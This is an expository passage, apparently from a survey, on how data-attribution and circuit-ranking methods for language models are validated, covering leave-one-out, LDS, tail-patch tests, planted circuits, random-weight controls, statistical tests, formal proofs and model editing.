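Averaging over seeds treats chance as a nuisance, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare whole distributions of retrained models. If X is the result of training on all the data and Y is the result of training without one example, they suggest several ways of measuring the example's effect:

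- the difference between the averages of X and Y
- the increase in variance from X to Y
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results in one distribution have to move to turn it into the other.

Suppose the loss on a question is 1 after every training run with the example, but 0 or 2 with equal probability without it. The average is 1 in both cases, so a leave-one-out test averaged over many seeds would show no effect. But the variance rises from 0 to 1, and the Wasserstein distance is also 1. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found handwritten digits like this in a standard image dataset, and confirmed by retraining that removing them changed the spread much more than the average. A developer who wants training to give repeatable results would need to know about such examples.

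### Two documents that state the same fact

More seeds don't help with duplication. Suppose that documents A and B both state a fact, and that document C doesn't state it but teaches the model how to answer questions of that form. The probability that the model gives the right answer depends on which documents it trained on:

| Training documents | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
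| B and C, or A and C | 0.93 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only, or B only | 0.88 |
| C only | 0.05 |
| none | 0 |

Removing A or B alone lowers the probability by 0.02, and removing C lowers it by 0.05. A correct leave-one-out ranking therefore puts C first and puts A and B, the two documents that state the fact, last. But removing A and B together lowers the probability by 0.90. Similarly, removing two components that back each other up can do far more damage than removing either one.

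Influence functions add up separate estimates, so even perfectly accurate scores for A and B would predict a drop of only 0.04. Removing the fact from the model requires finding the group of examples.

### Removing the highest-ranked group

Researchers can test how well a ranking works for groups of examples by removing the top-ranked examples together and retraining the model. In the example above, the top two documents in the leave-one-out ranking are C and either A or B, and removing them lowers the probability by only 0.07. A ranking that puts A and B first does much better on this test, even though it is wrong about the effect of removing each document alone.

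Li and colleagues ran such a test on their full training set. For each of 10 test passages, they ranked all the sequences, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained GPT-2 small with three seeds. The table shows how much the perplexity of the test passage changed.

| Sequences removed | Highest-ranked: LoRIF | LoGRA | Lowest-ranked: LoRIF | LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
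| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Both methods clearly separate helpful sequences from harmful ones. Removing data also reduces the number of training steps, but this can't explain the contrast, because removing the lowest-ranked quarter cuts just as many steps and improves the predictions. The differences between the two methods are small, and with only 10 test passages, most of the differences for the highest-ranked groups could be due to chance.

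A group test doesn't show whether the order within the group is right, or which of its members mattered. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a language model with 67 million parameters learns grammar, validated its method with 270 models trained without different groups of data. It cautions that this doesn't mean the scores predict the size of a removal's effect, and that influence functions may miss redundant sentences that have an effect only when removed together.

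### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests scores on random groups instead of the highest-ranked ones. As with datamodels, the researcher trains models on random subsets of the data and records their outputs on a query. Adding up the scores of the examples in each subset gives a predicted output:

LDS = the rank correlation, over all subsets, between the predicted and actual outputs

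The researcher then averages this over queries. Li and colleagues used 100 subsets that each contained half of the data. They trained five models on each subset to reduce noise, so the test took 500 training runs. The best configuration of each method on GPT-2 small scored as follows:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 |
| LoRIF | 0.343 |
| LoGRA | 0.312 |
| TrackStar | 0.262 |
| GradDot (no curvature) | 0.058 |
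| Similarity of internal activations | 0.010 |

Curvature evidently matters a great deal, since GradDot, which ignores it, scored close to zero. But even EK-FAC's predictions account for only about 15% of the variation in the ranks of the outputs (the square of its 0.394 correlation), although some of the rest is noise that no method could predict.

The LDS can also miss duplication. Over the eight possible subsets of A, B and C, the leave-one-out effects have an LDS of 0.85, even though they rank C above the two documents that state the fact. Giving each document its average effect over the subsets, which is 0.45 for A and B and 0.05 for C, raises the LDS only to 0.93. The problem is worse with more copies. If ten documents state a fact, a random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in a thousand draws, so a test on 100 subsets would probably include none in which the model doesn't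 learn the fact.

### A short step of further training

Researchers can't feasibly train a model with 70 billion parameters hundreds of times to check a ranking. In the tail-patch test, they instead train the finished model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and measure how much the probability of the query text rises.

On OLMo-3-7B, the probability rose by 0.99% with LoRIF's best configuration, 0.55% with LoGRA, 0.41% with GradDot and 0.14% with activation similarity. On Apertus-70B, it rose by 0.39% with LoRIF and 0.18% with LoGRA. Li and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of examples by hand for each model because they couldn't reproduce the very large batches of the original training.

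The tail-patch test measures the effect of adding examples, not removing them. One more step on document A would probably make the right answer more likely, even though the model would have learned the fact without A. In theory, the test also favors GradDot. For a very small step of plain gradient descent, the fall in the query's loss is proportional to the sum of the examples' GradDot scores, so GradDot would be guaranteed to win. It didn't win on OLMo, which suggests that the step was too large, or the compressed gradients too inaccurate, for this bias to decide the result.

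Berdoz and colleagues checked tail-patch scores against full retraining. They used small GPT-2-style models and counted any change in the probability of the text, up or down. On a model trained on two million tokens of literature, the top 20 examples chosen by their own method changed the probability by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25, the word-matching search, 61% for TrackStar and 43% for random examples. For four generated texts, they then retrained the model from scratch without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples. Removing the examples chosen by their own method raised the loss most, so their method ranked first on both tests.

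They conclude that the tail-patch score is a valid substitute for retraining, but four texts are weak evidence. Both tests ranked the same method highest, but this doesn't show that they would agree on the other methods. Li and colleagues offer broader support from GPT-2 small, where tail-patch scores rose roughly linearly with the LDS across many configurations, with activation similarity the main exception. Many of these configurations are the same few methods with more or less compression, so part of the agreement shows only that less compression improves results on both tests.

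### Planted facts, copies and distractors

Researchers can test a ranking method with planted facts, which avoids retraining the model each time a training example is removed. They invent facts, train a model on documents that state them, and check whether the method ranks those documents first when the model answers a question about one of the facts. Because the facts are fictitious, the model can't have learned them from anything else.

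In October 2026, Yu and colleagues used this approach to vary one property of the data at a time. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented functions and rules, using 1 to 50 differently worded documents per fact. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method places in its top N.

For the invented functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors about other functions cut TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents.

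A method can have low recall with 50 copies and still estimate removal effects well. Removing one of the 50 should change almost nothing, so even a perfect leave-one-out ranking could have low recall. A distractor may also have a real effect, as document C does, by teaching the model to answer questions of that form. Low recall with a single document is stronger evidence of bad estimates, because that document is the only source of the fact and removing it should have a large effect. The other gradient methods had a recall below 0.35 in that case. For the invented rules, no gradient method had a recall above 0.32 with any number of copies.

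Yu and colleagues recommend using the negative log-odds and counting only the top tokens. With 50 copies and distractors, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised GradDot's recall from 0.01 to 0.30. Using the negative log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

They also tested these changes by retraining with eight seeds, using a separate collection of real facts. After they removed the largest number of top-ranked documents, accuracy fell by 8% with standard TRAK and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Counting only the top tokens made little difference here. The improvement therefore extends beyond finding planted documents. However, the best number of tokens to count depends on the data, and a developer has no known answers to help choose it.

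### Can a text search do as well?

BM25's success in that experiment depended on distinctive names. DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, removed this advantage by replacing a name in the documents that support a fact with a related but wrong one, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". The model then learned a consistent falsehood, and the question shared fewer words with its source. The table shows the share of supporting documents that each method found in its top 50.

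| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GradDot | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC | 0.47 | 0.49 | not run |

In tests by Jiao and colleagues, cosine similarity of gradients beat BM25, a text search method, on every model. GradDot did worse than BM25 on the largest model, where comparing activations worked as well as comparing gradients. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that attribution consistently beats text search and other simple baselines. In earlier tests, where questions and sources shared more words, BM25 often came first. Attribution is therefore more likely to be worth its extra computation for tracing facts when a search for rare words would not find the source.

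DATE-LM also tests two other uses, and no method was best at all three. One of these two is choosing text for further training. A one-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7% on seven standard tests after training on randomly chosen text, 47.5% with text chosen by BM25, and 47.6% with text chosen by gradient similarity, which took about 11 times as much computation.

The other use is finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, scored 0.70 out of 1 with Llama-3.2-1B, but 0.48 when the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests. WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them. Refusals may well influence how a model responds to unsafe requests, so ranking them highly may be correct attribution, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to delete only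 the unsafe examples.

### Do influence functions fail on large language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The paper gives three reasons. The curvature calculation is inevitably inaccurate for such large models, fine-tuning may stop before the weights settle, and a change in the weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

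Later work answers some of these points. On the second, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long enough training run, even if the loss has many minima. The third is less damaging than it sounds, because the influence formula multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of the measure and so estimates a change in output. But the measure is usually the loss on one text, which may be a poor guide to behaviour such as refusing requests. The gains that Yu and colleagues achieved show that some failures came from the choice of loss rather than from the idea of influence functions.

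Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) combined retraining with tracing in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models after removing every sentence they could find that contained a given grammatical pattern or supported a given fact. They tested influence scores only on cases that the original model got right and the matching model got wrong. To isolate the pattern or fact, they subtracted each sentence's score for a wrong version of the query from its score for the right version.

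For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while BM25 reached 100%. Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

The scores did worse on facts. At most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences from Wikipedia mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. In another collection of text, at most 35% did. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, about two-thirds of the top ten from Wikipedia mentioned only one half.

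That may be less of a failure than it seems. The model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of those right. Evidently, a model does not always need sentences that state a fact directly to answer correctly. The second model also got about 160 facts right that the first got wrong, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to the removal of competing answers. However, they used only one seed, so some of the gains and losses may just be differences between two training runs.

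## How can a ranking be checked when removal is not possible?

Researchers who can't remove every component or training example have several substitutes, which differ in what they require:

| Check | Requirements |
|---|---|
| A sample of real removals | the model's weights, and at least one run per removal |
| Planted circuits | only the scoring method, since researchers build the model themselves |
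| Randomised controls | the model's weights and design |
| Statistical tests of a circuit | the weights, and many runs with parts of the model ablated |
| Formal proofs | the weights, and a model small enough for proof software |
| Stand-in models | a similar model that the researcher can open or retrain |
| Acting on the ranking | the ability to change weights or activations |

### A few real removals

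The largest model that Li and Subramani studied has 350,208 neurons. Suppose a researcher removes 300 of them at random, one at a time, and none has an effect above some chosen threshold. If a share p of all the neurons had such an effect, the probability of missing them all would be about (1 − p)^300. That probability is below 5% only if p is above about 1%, so at 95% confidence there could still be up to about 3,500 neurons with such an effect. Lowering that limit to 35 would take about 30,000 removals without finding one.

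Random sampling is even worse at finding small groups of neurons that work together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The six layers that contain them have 86,016 MLP neurons, so a random sample of 300 from those layers would have a 2% chance of including any of the six. Even a sample that included one would probably not reveal the group, because removing any one of the six does almost no damage.

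Removing all six neurons together changed the model's predictions a lot. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median KL divergence from its normal predictions was 4.99, where zero would mean no change. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they set neurons to zero one after another in six models. The models worked almost normally at first, then suddenly collapsed. A spot check should therefore include removing high-ranked components together, and removing random sets for comparison.

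To find such groups, Shilov and colleagues used gradients to score neurons on ten million prompts and recorded the top five in each layer for each prompt. They connected pairs of neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then split the resulting graph into groups. They tested the groups by ablation on another ten million prompts. The method still misses a great deal, since a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer's MLP neurons on only 10.3% of those prompts.

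Sampling across score levels shows whether low scores are trustworthy. Suppose the researcher spends the 300 removals on the top 100 neurons, a random 100 from ranks 101 to 10,000, and a random 100 from the rest. If 60 of the top 100 have an effect when removed, that supports the high scores. If 5 of the middle 100 also have an effect, that would suggest the middle band contains about 495 important neurons, far more than the top 100 do. The disadvantage is that this method sets a weaker limit on how many important neurons the lowest band could contain. Even if none of the 100 sampled there has an effect, the band could still contain about 10,000 important ones.

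### Using measured errors to correct the rest

Each real removal also reveals how wrong the estimate for that component was. *When Attribution Patching Lies* offers a reliability score that can suggest which estimates to check, but Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses the measured errors to improve estimates that nobody has checked. For one prompt and one layer, it works as follows:

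1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching, and sort the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Patch a few neurons from each group, and record the difference between the true effect and the estimate.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Use the true effects for all patched neurons, and add the median difference from step 2 to every other estimate.

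The median matters because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, their median is 0.03 but their mean is 0.204, and using the mean would make most estimates worse.

The researchers patched 256 neurons per layer and compared Guided-AP with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer. The sample has to include ordinary neurons, because when the researchers took the median error from only the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma. In Gemma, a plain random sample worked about as well as one spread over the eight groups.

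However, better estimates don't necessarily give a better ranking. Adding the same number to all unpatched estimates doesn't change their order from most positive to most negative, and both methods already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

A second version of Guided-AP learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any patching on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. The measured examples were probably unrepresentative, because the researchers had measured heads only on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large. Errors learned on one task or model therefore need checking before use on another.

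### Models with planted circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so a sample of removals can't show whether a method has found it. Researchers therefore build models with known circuits, such as Tracr models, which they compile from written programs. But a Tracr model separates used and unused parts more neatly than an ordinary model does. Most of its weights and activations are zero, so even ranking components by weight size could look excellent.

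Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic models to follow known circuits. They started with a Tracr program and assigned each of its steps to a component of a new transformer, leaving some components without a step. Training then had three goals:

- The transformer should give the right answer.
- If a step of the program takes its value from another input, and the matching component takes its activation from that input, the program and the transformer should still agree.
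- If a component without a step takes its activation from another input, the answer should not change.

The third goal is the main innovation. Without it, training can produce a transformer that gives the right answers but does part of the computation outside the planned circuit. The collection has 86 models, 85 from Tracr programs and one with a simplified IOI circuit.

ACDC, which tests connections one by one, recovered the circuits best on 16 of these models, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG's. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the trained models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models met the second and third goals perfectly. EAP's poor result may therefore be partly a side effect of how the circuits were planted.

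The true answer also depends on the ablation method. Under mean ablation, only components in the planned circuit had an effect, but under zero ablation others did too. The third training goal allows an unused component to add a constant, and zero ablation can do damage by removing it, as with the neuron whose activation is always 10.

In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested methods on a planted IOI circuit and on ordinary models. For the planted circuit, they report AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring would give about 0.5. For the ordinary models, the table shows CMD, for which 0 is the best score.

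| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC | GPT-2: CMD | Qwen-2.5: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG on activations did best on the planted circuit and very well on the two ordinary models. But exact patching did worse than random on the planted circuit and best on GPT-2. Using average activations helped EAP on the planted circuit and hurt it on GPT-2. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since AUROC measures how well a method finds the right connections, while CMD measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Either way, the method that does best on planted circuits won't necessarily do best elsewhere.

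Gupta and colleagues found that their models resemble ordinary ones more than Tracr's do, both in the distribution of their weights and in how their accuracy changes when ACDC prunes them. However, the ordinary models in that comparison were trained on the same small tasks. Each planted model runs one simple algorithm, and the IOI model has only six layers with four heads each. Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, in which a method that fails on such easy models will also fail on large ones. The result for exact patching on GPT-2 is a reason to doubt even that claim.

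### Scores on a model with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found apparent activity in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar control. It uses the example of BERT with random weights, a network that has learned nothing. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network carries information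 about its input words from layer to layer. A probe can find that information even though the network has no mechanism for judging reviews.

To test a finding against this possibility, a researcher can run the same analysis on many copies of the model, each with randomised weights. If there are 99 copies and the trained model scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100. The paper also suggests subtler controls, such as randomising only one block or using a checkpoint from early in training.

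One way to test a score meant to estimate removal effects is to randomise the model's weights and recompute the score. If a component's score stays the same, it can't be measuring how much the trained model depends on that component. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. Some methods produced nearly the same map after randomisation, because they were mostly tracing edges in the picture. A ranking of components by their number of connections would also fail, since randomising the weights leaves the connections in place.

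A method can be accurate even if it gives high scores to some components of a random network. A random network also computes an output, and an accurate method should detect that removing one of its components changes that output. But it would be wrong to claim that these components carry out a learned task, such as judging film reviews.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this control a low bar. The control can't show which of two circuits a model depends on when either would be enough, because both could score far above any random network. The paper calls this the deeper problem and recommends more targeted interventions to solve it.

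### Statistical tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns common claims about circuits into three tests. The tests require ablating the proposed circuit, its connections and the rest of the model, but not every component separately.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of the rest of the model are unrelated to the full model's scores. If they are still related, the circuit is missing something relevant to the task.

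The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains connections it doesn't need. Nobody knows in advance how much change to expect from removing an unneeded connection, so the researchers create unneeded connections by adding a random path to the circuit. They remove one of these connections and measure the change. They repeat this many times and compare the results with the change from removing each original connection.

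| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The circuits may still be useful despite these failures. Shi and colleagues also compared them with random circuits and concluded that they were far from random. In two of the circuits, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

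The equivalence test is strict in one respect. It counts how often the circuit scores lower than the model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored 0.001 lower on every prompt would fail.

All three tests are lenient in another respect. A circuit passes when the test finds no significant evidence against it, so a weak test is easy to pass. A circuit that does worse than the model on 7 of 10 prompts would pass, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 34% of the time. At 70 of 100 prompts, that probability falls below 0.01%, and the circuit would fail. A pass therefore means little unless the researcher reports how many prompts the test used and how large a difference it could have detected.

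### Proofs over a range of inputs

Statistical tests cover a sample of inputs, and a circuit may behave differently on inputs just outside it. Suppose that a model computes

f(x) = x + 0.1 × max(0, x − 1)

and that the proposed circuit keeps only the first term. On any sample of inputs between 0 and 1, the circuit matches the model perfectly. Between 1 and 2, it falls short by up to 0.1. A proof can cover every number from 0 to 2 at once and show that the difference is never more than 0.1.

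Hadad and colleagues apply this idea to circuits in neural networks. For a circuit C, a range of inputs Z and a tolerance δ, they ask proof software to establish that

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

The components outside the circuit have fixed activations. The researchers join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a single input, and the software calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ. They also prove a second kind of guarantee, in which the input stays fixed and the activations outside the circuit take every value they could have on any input in Z. They then don't have to choose one replacement value, but they still have to choose Z.

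The proofs can also guide the search for a small circuit. A simple search removes one component at a time and requires a new proof after each removal, so a network with 1,000 components takes about 1,000 proofs. Repeating the search until every remaining component is necessary could take up to a million proofs. A faster search needs about 10, but guarantees only that at least one component in the circuit is necessary. None of these searches rules out cases like the exclusive-or circuit, where removing two components together does no harm.

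Hadad and colleagues report that tiny changes to the input could break circuits selected by sampling, while theirs came with guarantees against this. But they tested image classifiers that are standard in research on proof software, which are far smaller than current language models. The method also suits text less well than images. A slightly brightened picture is still a realistic input, but most points close to a word's vector don't correspond to any word, so a proof would cover many inputs that the model never receives.

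### Smaller models as stand-ins

Outsiders who can use a model only through a chat window can't apply any of these checks to its components, so they usually study an open model that seems similar. Developers do the same when retraining their own model for a check, such as the linear datamodeling score, would take too much computation.

A ranking of individual neurons doesn't transfer between models, because neuron 500 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another. Even among GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that just 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. Broader patterns are more stable, such as which tasks share neurons, the pattern studied in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*.

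Model size also matters. Self-repair was much stronger in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest, so someone who used the smallest as a stand-in would wrongly conclude that the largest could do without the ablated heads.

The evidence is more encouraging for training data. Alaa Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry reported in 2025 that when the training data changes, the predictions of small and large language models generally change in similar ways. This supports using small models to compare whole datasets, but it is weaker support for using them to rank single examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that the most influential texts for its smaller models often shared words with the query, while those for its larger models were more often related by theme. A small model could therefore miss texts that influence a large model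 because of their theme.

A researcher can partly check a stand-in by repeating the experiment on models of several sizes from the same family. If the result is stable from the smallest to the largest open model, it is more likely to hold in a larger one. If it changes steadily with size, as self-repair did in Pythia, the researcher can at least tell in which direction the stand-in's result is off.

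### Acting on the ranking

If a ranking identifies the components behind a behaviour, changing those components should change the behaviour. This is an attractive test because it resembles what many people want to use rankings for. But a successful change shows that a component can control the behaviour, not that the model normally depends on it. Suppose that

output = A + B

with A at 1 and B at 0. Removing B has no effect, since it is already at 0, but setting B to −1 cancels A completely. An editor who tried only B would succeed, and might wrongly conclude that the behaviour came from B.

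In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing and used it to locate facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, in the MLP blocks of a model's middle layers. They also introduced a method that replaced a fact by editing one of these blocks, and its success seemed to confirm the location. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results for individual facts were no guide to which layer was best to edit. They could change a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The tracing results were related to success for only one kind, and even there, knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

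This shows that successful editing can't confirm where a model retrieves facts, and that an engineer who wants to edit a model should test several layers directly. Causal tracing may still have been right about the location.

Research on toxic language led to a similar correction. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues identified neurons in GPT-2 whose output weights promoted toxic words. They then trained the model to prefer harmless text and found that these weights hardly changed. The model had instead learned to avoid activating the neurons, and it became toxic again when the team made them easier to activate. This showed that the neurons could produce toxic text, but not how much of the improvement came from activating them less. Yushi Yang and colleagues later ablated the most toxic neurons and concluded that they accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The rest came from small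 changes spread over many other neurons.

How a researcher changes the components can matter as much as which ones they choose. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranked the numbers in a model's internal representations by how closely they were related to grammatical features such as gender. In one test on Spanish, ablating the top 50 caused errors in only 1% of cases. Shifting the same 50 towards their values for the other gender caused errors in 49%, and in 37% the model produced the right word with the wrong gender. The shift shows that these 50 numbers can control gender, but the ablation suggests that the model could do without them. Someone who had seen only the shift results could easily have concluded that the model depended on these numbers.

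Random controls are as useful here as for ablation. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested neurons that an earlier paper had linked to false answers. Switching off seven to nine of them lowered accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points on general trivia questions and 0.9 points on biomedical ones. Switching off random neurons in the same layers did not have this effect, so the chosen neurons matter. But the effects were much smaller than those the earlier paper reported from amplifying such neurons, and if these neurons mainly produced false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy.
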